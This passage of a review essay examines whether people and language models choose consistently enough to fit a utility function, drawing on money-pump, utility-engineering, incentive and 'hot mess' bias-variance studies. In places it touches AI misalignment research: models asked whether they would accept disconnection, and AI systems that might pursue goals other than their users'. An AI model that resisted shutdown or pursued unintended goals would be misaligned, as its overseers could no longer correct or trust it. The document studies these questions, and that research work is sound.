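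With 50 assets, Markowitz's method requires estimates of 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, which measure how each pair of assets moves together. Equal division requires no estimates. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal calculated that with 50 assets the optimizers would need about 500 years of data to outperform equal division. They would need less data with fewer assets or more predictable returns.

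The optimizers did badly because they treated poor estimates as accurate. An investor who allowed properly for her uncertainty might stay close to equal shares and still be maximizing expected utility, so the result doesn't show that this is the wrong aim.

Equal division is an inconsistent policy, however. Suppose a pension plan offers two nearly identical share funds and one bond fund. An investor who divides her money equally puts two thirds of it into shares. With one share fund and two nearly identical bond funds, she would put in only one third. She could have had the same mix of shares and bonds under either plan, so no fixed attitude to risk explains both choices. A rule can therefore outperform sophisticated optimizers and still make the risk a person takes depend on an irrelevant detail of the menu. This dependence could be costly, and the portfolio study did not measure it.

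### Savage's small worlds

Gigerenzer thinks the axioms of expected utility theory apply only in what Leonard Savage called small worlds. In a small world, the agent knows every state that might occur and every consequence of each action in each state. A lottery is an example, because you can list the tickets and the prizes.

Savage gave chess and planning a picnic as examples of problems outside his theory. Chess has exact rules, but Gigerenzer notes that it has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for any person or machine to list. A picnic seems simple, but nobody can list everything that might happen. Savage summed up his theory with the proverb "look before you leap", and contrasted it with the advice to cross a bridge when you come to it. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to follow the first proverb by settling every decision of a lifetime in advance.

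Gigerenzer concludes that coherence can't tell people how to decide outside small worlds. Part of his argument is that people can't check whether they are coherent. You would need 45 comparisons to check that you had a preference between every pair of ten websites, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for the roughly 1.1 billion websites that existed in 2016.

That shows coherence is hard to check, but not that it is hard to achieve. If you scored every website and always chose the one with the higher score, your preferences would be complete and transitive without your having to compare all the pairs. Chess programs also can't list every game, but they play extremely well by estimating how good each position is and choosing moves that lead to good ones.

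A person in a large world also faces many small problems. If you have circular preferences among three things on a table, a trader can exploit them no matter how uncertain the rest of your life is. Savage's limits are a better argument against the claim that a single utility function covers everything an agent does, because that function would have to cover situations nobody has thought of.

### When better thinking is less consistent

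Some useful rules do produce cycles. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, gives the example of a buyer comparing three cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

If a car buyer considers safety only when prices are equal, she always buys the cheapest car. Her choices are consistent, but she will accept a much more dangerous car to save a few dollars. She can improve on this by ignoring price differences under $1,000, but her preferences can then become circular. She may prefer A to B and B to C because the first car in each pair is safer, yet prefer C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper.

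She could avoid the circle by treating each safety star as worth $500. This would take both facts into account and put A first, C second and B last. The trade-off depends on how much effort she can put in, since weighing twenty features may not be as easy as weighing two.

Thorstad argues that sophisticated thinkers are especially prone to inconsistency because they have more information and more ways to use it. Suppose you compare two cereals carefully, then buy the winner every week out of habit. The maker of that cereal gradually shrinks the box and raises the price. One week you compare the two again and switch, although neither has changed since the previous week. You could have avoided this reversal by never reconsidering, but you would have kept buying the worse cereal. You could also have compared them every week, but that would have taken more time or required a cruder method.

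Thorstad supports this account by observing that researchers find fewer inconsistencies in animals than in people. The animal evidence fits this pattern only loosely. Worms with 302 neurons prefer one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Slime molds, which have no neurons, change their preferences between two foods when a third appears. So having a simple nervous system, or none at all, doesn't guarantee consistency.

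A mathematical argument also supports being approximately coherent. Suppose you are 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. You would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so you would spend $1.20 to get back $1, whatever the weather. If you lowered both figures to 55%, you would lose 10 cents instead of 20.

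You would also be more accurate. One way to measure inaccuracy is to add up the squared distances between your confidence in each statement and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. At 60% each, your inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. At 55% each it is 0.505, and at 50% each it is 0.5. The philosophers Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona have shown that, for a range of inaccuracy measures, moving incoherent degrees of belief straight toward the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate in every possible world.

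Thorstad accepts these results but points out that they compare sets of beliefs and leave out how people reach them. People should fix inconsistent beliefs if doing so takes no time or effort. But a person with limited time may learn more by checking the forecast than by making sure that their guesses for rain and no rain add up to 100%.

### The search for costly inconsistency

If inconsistency does people much harm, researchers should be able to find cases of it. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the literature for such cases. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, none of which showed a person repeatedly losing money because of circular choices. They also found no demonstrated harm in 200 publications on violations of regularity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hundreds of studies have shown that people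 respond differently when the same facts are worded differently, but the only signs of harm came from a few negotiation studies, in which some business students' course grades depended on the deals they reached.

The largest search covered preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. For example, someone might choose a fairly safe lottery ticket over a long shot, but value the safe ticket at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader can sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safe ticket, and buy that back for $3, leaving her with no ticket and $2 less than she started with.

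Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people lose money in this way. In one experiment, 33% of participants' choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of such trades and fell below 5% after nine. In another, a group that could be exploited any number of times went from 55 reversals to 1 after three trades. In a third, all but 2 of 54 people stopped making reversals after three rounds. In the fourth, trading didn't make reversals less common but reduced their average cost by 39%.

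Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions, and only one seemed worth pursuing. In it, people bet more on two things both being true than on one of them alone, but the bets were hypothetical. An older experiment had found a similar result with real money.

The lack of examples is striking, but Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't evidence that inconsistency is harmless. Most of the studies didn't test for harm. Researchers may have thought the harm was too obvious to need testing, or they may have looked for it, found none and left the result unpublished.

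The four experiments also support part of the coherence argument, the claim that losses put pressure on an agent to become consistent. Most of these participants became more consistent once a trader took their money. In a separate experiment with real money but no trader, people made six such pairs of decisions and their reversals did not become rarer. Other experiments without a trader did find a decline, so exploitation isn't the only thing that reduces reversals. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then showed them where their choices broke those axioms. Many participants revised their choices to fit.

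Arkes and colleagues go further and argue that successful behavior can require inconsistency. One of their examples is a polite guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two. Like the food-maximizing foragers, the guest is consistent once we describe his options fully, because taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one.

A rule that Berg and Gigerenzer describe is harder to reconcile with consistent choice. A busy shopper looks only at the first and last items in a long catalogue and picks the better one. If the publisher rearranges the pages, she may choose something else from the same goods. Nothing she cares about has changed, so her choices really are inconsistent. She may still be right to use the rule if reading the whole catalogue would take more time than a better purchase is worth.

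Two studies suggest that consistency may bring little benefit. In one, with more than 800 participants, those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for risk attitudes. In the other, more than 100 academics, nearly all of them economists, estimated probabilities related to prostate cancer screening. The consistency of their estimates did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

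But one of Arkes and colleagues' own examples shows a possible harm from inconsistency. Legal professionals read realistic rape cases in which a DNA match was the main evidence. When the file gave the test's reliability as conditional probabilities, 45% voted to convict. When it gave the same information as numbers of people out of a total, 32% did. Arkes and colleagues use this to argue that courts should present evidence consistently. It also means that some defendants could go to prison because of how an expert phrased a statistic, even if no trader exploits the inconsistency.

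### What a trader could take

Newer work uses shopping records to estimate how much money a trader could extract from inconsistent shoppers. The money pump index, which economists proposed in 2011, expresses this amount as a share of spending. The shopper described earlier violated GARP by spending $8 on each of two days when she could have bought the other day's basket for $7. A trader who could buy at both days' prices could get her two baskets for $14 and charge her the $16 she spent. The $2 profit divided by her $16 of spending gives an index of 12.5%.

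*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) presents a faster way to calculate the average index when a shopper's choices form many overlapping cycles. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Kader applied the method to supermarket records of 396 households that violated GARP. These households could in theory have been exploited, but the records don't show that anyone exploited them. A trader would have had to know each household's purchases, get both sets of prices and persuade the household to buy from him.

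Shoppers can also waste money without violating GARP. Suppose someone buys three oranges at $2 each one week and one orange at $1 the next. Some utility function fits both purchases, because she couldn't have afforded three oranges in the second week with the dollar she spent. But if she had bought one orange in the first week and three in the second, she would have paid $5 instead of $7 for the same four oranges. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) counts this as a money pump too. A shopper avoids such losses only if her purchases fit a more restrictive kind of utility function, the value of the goods minus what she pays for them.

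The clearest losses in field data come from people choosing a plainly worse option. A working-paper version of *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) cites bank records in which people used credit in ways that cost them more than an available alternative. Their choices were dominated in the ordinary sense, and the lenders profited without leading them through a series of trades. Such losses are good evidence that competence saves people money, but they don't show that circular preferences caused the harm.

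### Consistency and wealth

The best evidence that consistency matters outside the laboratory comes from the Netherlands. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of consistency had 15–19% more household wealth.

In the experiment, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, and each account had an equal chance of being the one paid out. The average score on Afriat's efficiency index was 0.881, which means that budgets would have to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations of GARP. People with more income or education scored higher, and older people scored lower.

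Choi and colleagues then compared these scores with the wealth of 517 households, using the score of the person who managed each household's money. The link between score and wealth remained after they allowed for income, education and family structure, and it changed little when they added income from earlier years. They interpret the score as a measure of a general ability to make good decisions.

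This is stronger evidence for the value of consistency than anything Arkes and colleagues found in their search, but it is still correlational. Wealthier people may have had more practice with financial choices, or care and numeracy may improve both scores and savings. Some bad decisions also score well. Someone who always put every point into the same account would get a perfect 1, even though that account was often the more expensive one and both were equally likely to pay. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 did almost exactly that.

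Passing GARP also doesn't mean that a person maximizes expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito found that many participants in experiments like this one made choices that fit some utility function but not expected utility. Halevy and Mayraz point out that consistent choices can be described equally well as following a decision rule or as maximizing utility.

If the Dutch scores measured a general ability, people who choose consistently in an experiment should also choose consistently in a shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. Each customer made 22 choices between two accounts, much like those in the Dutch study, and the researchers had records of their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months.

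The average scores were almost the same, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But a person's score in one setting was uncorrelated with their score in the other, as were their results on three other measures of consistency. In the experiment, 77% of people were clearly more consistent than if the researchers had shuffled their choices among the budgets. Only 23% were in the supermarket, and people who passed this test in the experiment were no more likely than others to pass it in the supermarket.

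Consistency carried over between similar tasks. Among 302 other customers, those who were more consistent about risk also tended to be more consistent when sharing money with a stranger (a correlation of 0.41) and when dividing a budget between ham and tomatoes (0.31). Using the same rule of thumb in different tasks may explain part of this. People who chose near the middle of the range when dividing money between risky accounts were more than twice as likely as others to do the same when sharing money with a stranger.

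Some of the gap between the experiment and the supermarket probably comes from poor measurement. Chen and colleagues had to estimate each shopper's budget from monthly averages, and people's tastes shifted toward vegetables in spring, which can look like inconsistency over two years. But correlations within the supermarket data were also low, both across kinds of food and across years. The Dutch link with wealth suggests that consistency in an experiment reflects something useful, but the Chinese results give little reason to think that a person has one utility function, or even one general tendency to be consistent, across settings.

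## Whether language models' stated choices fit a utility function

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are easy to test for consistency. An experimenter can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. But most of these tests ask which of two described outcomes the model would prefer, and the model gets neither. We need other evidence to learn whether it acts on its stated preferences.

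### From pairwise choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Their method had four steps:

1. They described two outcomes, labeled A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".
2. They repeated the question, usually ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.
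3. They did this for a selection of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on pairs that looked close, and fitted a utility function to the results.
4. They checked whether that function predicted the model's choices in pairs they had not used for the fit.

Because a model's answers vary, the fitted function has to allow for some randomness. It treats an outcome's utility as varying from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

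P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z.

Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. If a model picks a kayak over a parrot in 79% of choices, the kayak's average utility is 0.8 higher than the parrot's. If it picks the parrot over $10 in 76% of choices, the parrot's average utility is 0.7 higher than the $10's. The kayak is then 1.5 above the $10, so the model should pick the kayak over the $10 in 93% of choices. If the model usually takes the $10, these utilities don't fit its choices.

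A high accuracy score is easier to get than this example suggests. A prediction counts as correct if the function favors whichever outcome the model picked more often, even if the model picked the kayak only 55% of the time. The function also has two fitted numbers for every outcome, and it can't predict anything about an outcome that wasn't in the fit. High accuracy therefore supports only a narrow version of the prediction claim, that the function predicts new answers to the same kind of question about the same outcomes.

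### The trend with scale

Larger and more capable models chose more consistently. The fitted utilities predicted more of their choices, and their preferences among three outcomes formed cycles less often. The rate of cycles fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. As models became more capable, the fitted utility of a lottery came closer to its expected utility. This held even when models had to estimate the odds themselves, such as the odds of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. This result is better evidence for expected utility than a lack of cycles in the models' preferences, which shows only that a ranking exists.

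In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This partly answers Ngo's complaint that nobody has explained what an agent's inner preferences are. But it shows only that the model contains this information, which it may not use to decide anything else.

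We would expect this trend from the coherence argument, but it could have other causes. A weak model may misread the question or pick whichever option comes first, so some of the improvement may just reflect better reading. Cycles are also unlikely when outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid strike. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues think comes from training on much of the same text. If models learn a consistent ranking from human writing, they can become consistent without being penalized for inconsistent choices.

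However, when models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, the more capable ones came closer to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern also common in people. A hyperbolic discounter might divide the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It would take $1,000 now over $1,150 in two months, because it values the later payment at only $958. If both payments were a year further away, it would value them at $455 and $479 and plan to wait for the $1,150. Once the year had passed, it would change its mind and take the $1,000. An agent that discounts at a constant rate never reverses its plans in this way.

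### When the order of the options decides

The question forces a model to choose even when it has no preference. When Mazeika and colleagues offered OpenAI's GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A", and it still answered "A" when they swapped the two options. With $10,000 it took the money in either order, and with $1,000 it took the car. They conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference. When they averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, the fitted utilities predicted other choices much better.

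The averaging may hide a preferential gap, like the one between Thornley's egg and album, rather than indifference. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it would prefer the car to $2,900 and $3,100 to the car. If it has a gap, it could still answer "A" in both orders at those prices, and a trader who controlled the order could get it to swap $3,100 for the car and then the car for $2,900. The three prices in the example are too far apart to show which is the case.

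Mazeika and colleagues checked whether wording mattered by testing GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with rephrased questions and different labels, and after long passages of software code. The fitted utilities were highly correlated across these versions. This suggests that the overall ranking is stable, but because the outcomes were so varied, the correlation could stay high even if many close comparisons changed.

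Some of the rankings they found are alarming. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

to the utility of saving N people in each country. If two countries have a = 1 but their values of b differ by 2.3, saving ten people in one is worth as much as saving one in the other. For GPT-4o, they calculated that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference if someone asks it directly. They take the fitted curve as evidence of a hidden value, but it also means that two ways of asking can give different answers.

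### Choices between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models the narrower task of choosing between investment portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). For seven models whose inner workings are open to inspection, they could read the probability of each answer directly instead of asking repeatedly. They also presented the portfolios in both orders and corrected for the effect of position.

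Every model consistently favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Eleven of the models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 on transitivity, where 1 means no three choices formed a cycle. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others and measured how much the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed. A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0.5 means the odds tripled or fell to a third, for example from 3:1 to 9:1. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller of two Llama models from Meta.

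This is a stricter test than biologists usually apply to animals, because a model can fail it without reversing its preference. Most of the models' rankings stayed fairly stable, and the change mattered only when the two portfolios were already close. The score is also lower for models that respond more strongly to differences between portfolios. Gemma 4 responded most strongly, while the small Llama model responded least, so its odds could not change much. When Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical models to respond with different strengths, the score fell from 0.95 for the weakest response to 0.50 for the strongest.

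Position had its largest effect on close choices. In the seven open models, it never decided a choice when one portfolio was better on both risk and return. It decided 14% of choices that involved a trade-off between the two, and 42% of those where the portfolios had about the same estimated utility. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' view that models choose by position when they have little or no preference.

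Buchanan and Foster then fitted a much simpler utility function than Mazeika and colleagues had used:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Consider a portfolio with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation, and another with a 12% return and a 40% standard deviation. The function favors the riskier one if β is below about 0.0037. The estimate was 0.003 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which should therefore take the risk, and 0.007 for GPT-4o, which should not.

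A function with so few parameters is a better test of the prediction claim, and it did fairly well. On menus that Buchanan and Foster had selected to make the estimates precise, it explained 89–98% of the variation in how strongly the open models favored one portfolio. On randomly selected menus, it explained 48–71%.

The estimates also depended on the wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact table instead of sentences, the small Llama model's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, while Gemma 4's barely changed. In the example above, the drop would switch the Llama model's predicted choice from the safer portfolio to the riskier one.

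Further training could set β almost exactly. Buchanan and Foster aimed for 0.0001 in one copy of the small Llama model and 0.0045 in another, then estimated 0.00009 and 0.0046. Both copies were highly consistent by most measures. This result illustrates the warning in *Revealed Rationality* that consistency does not restrict which objective a model has. It doesn't show that training for competence removes inconsistency, because this training directly penalized several kinds of inconsistency.

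### Time to think

The models in the portfolio study had to answer immediately, but many newer models can write out their reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that the models satisfied these axioms more often when they reasoned first.

One small Qwen model also came close to maximizing expected value when it reasoned. It switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff became larger, and it treated probabilities almost exactly as stated. But it strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. That preference fits expected utility theory only if the model assigned the unknown gamble less than a 50% chance of winning.

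When Tak and colleagues told models to feel even mild fear, the models never chose to gamble, whatever the payoff, but their scores on the axioms fell only modestly. A model can therefore stay fairly consistent under each prompt while its utility function changes from one prompt to the next. A starling's preference between meals also changes with its hunger, but that hunger reflects what the bird has eaten rather than a few words in a prompt.

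When Buchanan and Foster asked four of their models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the effect of position on the choices became stronger in all four and changed direction in one.

### Rankings created by averaging

Most of these studies average answers over both orders of the options before testing for consistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging can create a ranking that isn't present in the separate answers.

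Suppose a model compares three wrongs, A, B and C. With the options in one order, it judges A worse than B 90% of the time, B worse than C 60% of the time, and C worse than A 60% of the time, which is a cycle. With the order reversed, it judges B worse than A 60% of the time, A worse than C 90% of the time, and C worse than B 55% of the time, which is a cycle in the opposite direction. Averaged over both orders, it judges A worse than B 65% of the time, B worse than C 52.5% of the time, and A worse than C 65% of the time. The averages rank A worst, then B, then C, even though the model's judgments gave no ranking in either order.

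Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two short stories described the worse moral violation. The stories involved seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and sanctity, and came in six groups of decreasing severity. Each model judged each group in two orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

A single ranking of the seven principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets if the model had to follow it at least half the time in every pair, but only 8 if the threshold was 90%. Wasson and colleagues also found that in 13 sets the model could have been drawing at random from several consistent rankings.

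Passing in 36 sets is more than chance would produce. If a model's majority choice between each pair of principles were random, its choices would form a complete ranking of the seven principles in only about one set in 416. But reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 pairs of sets. In one case, it moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least serious. Even for the most stable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the results changed in three of its six pairs.

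When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. The four rankings were very similar, with physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any of the separate sets.

This is a serious problem for claims about what a model values, but it probably doesn't account for all the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found. They also averaged over orders, but found that order effects were rare in larger models. Wasson and colleagues grouped violations by severity, which probably made many of the choices close. Position also mattered most for close choices in the portfolio study. The models Wasson and colleagues tested also had to answer without reasoning first.

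### Two ways to ask for a price

Even if a model's answers to one question fit a utility function, its answers to another may imply a different function. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in which six models read a description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel and judged what that person would pay. The results therefore concern the models' judgments about someone else's preferences.

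Ford and colleagues sometimes asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Other times they showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good. Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay up to $450 for flight X and up to $500 for flight Y. If X costs $360 and Y costs $440, X is the better deal by $30, so the model's answer to the direct comparison should be that Y would have to be $30 cheaper.

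Depending on the model, the two methods gave statistically different figures in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons. In 1 to 6 of the 48, the model clearly favored different offers under the two methods. These cases resemble the preference reversals that traders have exploited in experiments with people.

Ford and colleagues then looked for the single set of dollar values that came closest to all of a model's average answers. The typical errors that remained were:

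| Item | Most consistent model | Least consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | $7.70 (2.1% of the price) | $18.40 (5.0%) |
| Apartment, per month | $38.30 (1.6%) | $142.30 (6.1%) |
| Hotel | $104.00 (18.9%) | $247.20 (44.9%) |

Ford and colleagues let each item have any value, so a better choice of values could not have made these errors smaller. They assumed that paying a dollar more always makes an offer a dollar worse. Given that assumption, even the claim that the models' choices fit a utility function fails when the two kinds of question are taken together. One set of values is still a useful approximation for flights and apartments, where the errors are small, but a poor one for hotels. People's stated prices also depend on how someone asks, and Ford and colleagues did not measure whether the models were worse than people.

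### Offering models what they prefer

The most direct test of whether fitted utilities matter is to offer a model something it ranks highly and see if it works harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran this test on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting government policies. They fitted a separate utility function for each model and kind of outcome. These 28 functions predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and the worst predicted 88.9%. Some of those choices were easy, because the model only had to prefer saving more members of the same group to saving fewer. But the functions also predicted 92.1% of choices between policies, which didn't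 involve comparing quantities.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described the task as a competition and said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Zhou and Ackerman gave the model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once with one from the bottom third. A panel of three other models compared the two texts in each of the 8,400 pairs without knowing which outcome went with which text.

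If the fitted utilities motivated the models, the texts written for high-ranked outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

A null result like this could mean that the models were already doing their best, or that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran the same tasks with other changes to the prompt:

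| First text | Second text | Wins for first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make a great effort | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-ranked outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

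When prompts promised funding for a children's hospital, also urging the models to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better and the judges could detect it. High-ranked outcomes produced no better work than the hospital promise without that urging, so the models still had room to improve.

Larger differences in utility didn't reliably improve the models' work either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models solved 57.7% of programming problems when a high-ranked outcome was at stake, 59.5% when a low-ranked one was, and 57.3% when nothing was.

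An agent that maximized these utilities and believed the offer would have used its spare ability to win the outcomes it ranked highest. The models may not have believed the sponsor's offer. They did weaker work when the outcome was harmful, which shows that they took some notice of what they were offered, but this could be a trained reaction to harmful text, since developers train models to avoid helping with harm. Training may also teach a model to do equally good work whatever the stakes, which is what most users want from an assistant. A small effect is still possible, since more than half of the comparisons ended in ties and the 95% interval extends to 53.6%.

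Under all these explanations, the fitted utilities had little influence on how well the models wrote. The ranking may still affect choices that are more like the original questions. Zhou and Ackerman describe another 2026 study, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did their tasks. Similarly, Mazeika and colleagues' models often named their highest-ranked option in response to open questions, but these still required them to pick something.

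The global claim requires a utility function that carries over from answering questions to doing work, and the functions fitted in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did not carry over. Cost kept Zhou and Ackerman from testing the most advanced models, and their tasks ended after a single piece of work. A model could still pursue a steady goal over a long task, but high accuracy on pairwise questions is not evidence that it would.

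## Whether AI systems act on consistent goals

An agent's mistakes can be evidence about its goals. An AI system that fails a task in the same way every time may be pursuing something other than what its user asked for, while a single goal is less likely to explain failures that vary between attempts.

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, so advanced AI might be a "hot mess" rather than single-mindedly pursuing one goal. He had four people list 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and institutions. Five other people ranked these by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behavior fits a single utility function. Entities ranked higher in intelligence tended to be ranked lower in coherence.

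A reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that it treats simple reactions as highly coherent. A thermostat, for example, gets a top score because its behavior is easy to describe. People who want many things are harder to describe, and the people rating coherence could have mistaken this for inconsistency.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used measurements instead of these opinions in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the part that is the same in every run, and variance, the part that changes between runs. They measured incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

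For software tasks, they counted each automatic test that the model's code failed as an error of 1. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of runs, the average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The share due to variance is therefore p:

| Result over ten runs | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
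| Fails five times | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Fails once | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Over many tests, the share is roughly the chance that a new run will pass a test that an earlier run failed. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a related formula based on probabilities, and they found similar patterns with other formulas.

The models tested were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. They repaired software and answered questions about science, general knowledge and their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept disconnection. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every run.

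The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues is that, in every setting, variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error on questions where they wrote more reasoning before answering or took more actions.

Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate, but their errors varied much more. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests the questions themselves could cause this, because a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the answer choices, while a long one can support any of them. The same pattern appeared in software repairs, where the model doesn't choose from a list, so that explanation is harder to apply there.

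On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, it made up the same share or more, though the trend was noisy. Better performance could explain part of any increase. If a small model always fails a software test and a larger one passes it half the time, variance's share of the error rises from 0% to 50%, even if both models have the same goal.

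When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and the bias stayed the same. An agent that deletes files or sends emails usually can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

### Small networks that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that walks downhill to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl, which was much steeper in some directions than in others. They used 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps each as training data.

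In the test, each network started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each, using its own previous output to choose the next step. The error is mostly bias if the runs all end on the same side of the lowest point, and mostly variance if they end scattered around it. Both kinds of error shrank as network size increased, but bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over many steps.

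The networks in this demonstration were far from being agents with goals of their own. They copied steps toward a fixed target, so the bias in the smaller ones came from poor imitation, not from pursuing a different target. Variance also has a different meaning here, because the networks always gave the same output for the same input and their results varied only with their starting points.

Hägele and colleagues take these results as a sign that advanced AI will fail on complex tasks in inconsistent ways, resembling industrial accidents. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. But if training mistakenly rewards the wrong goal, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable and make fewer errors of other kinds.

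### What variance says about goals

RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A very capable model with tiny errors, almost all due to variance, would count as incoherent but could still pursue goals that harm people. Another commenter added that the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to choose at random, so a perfect player could look incoherent.

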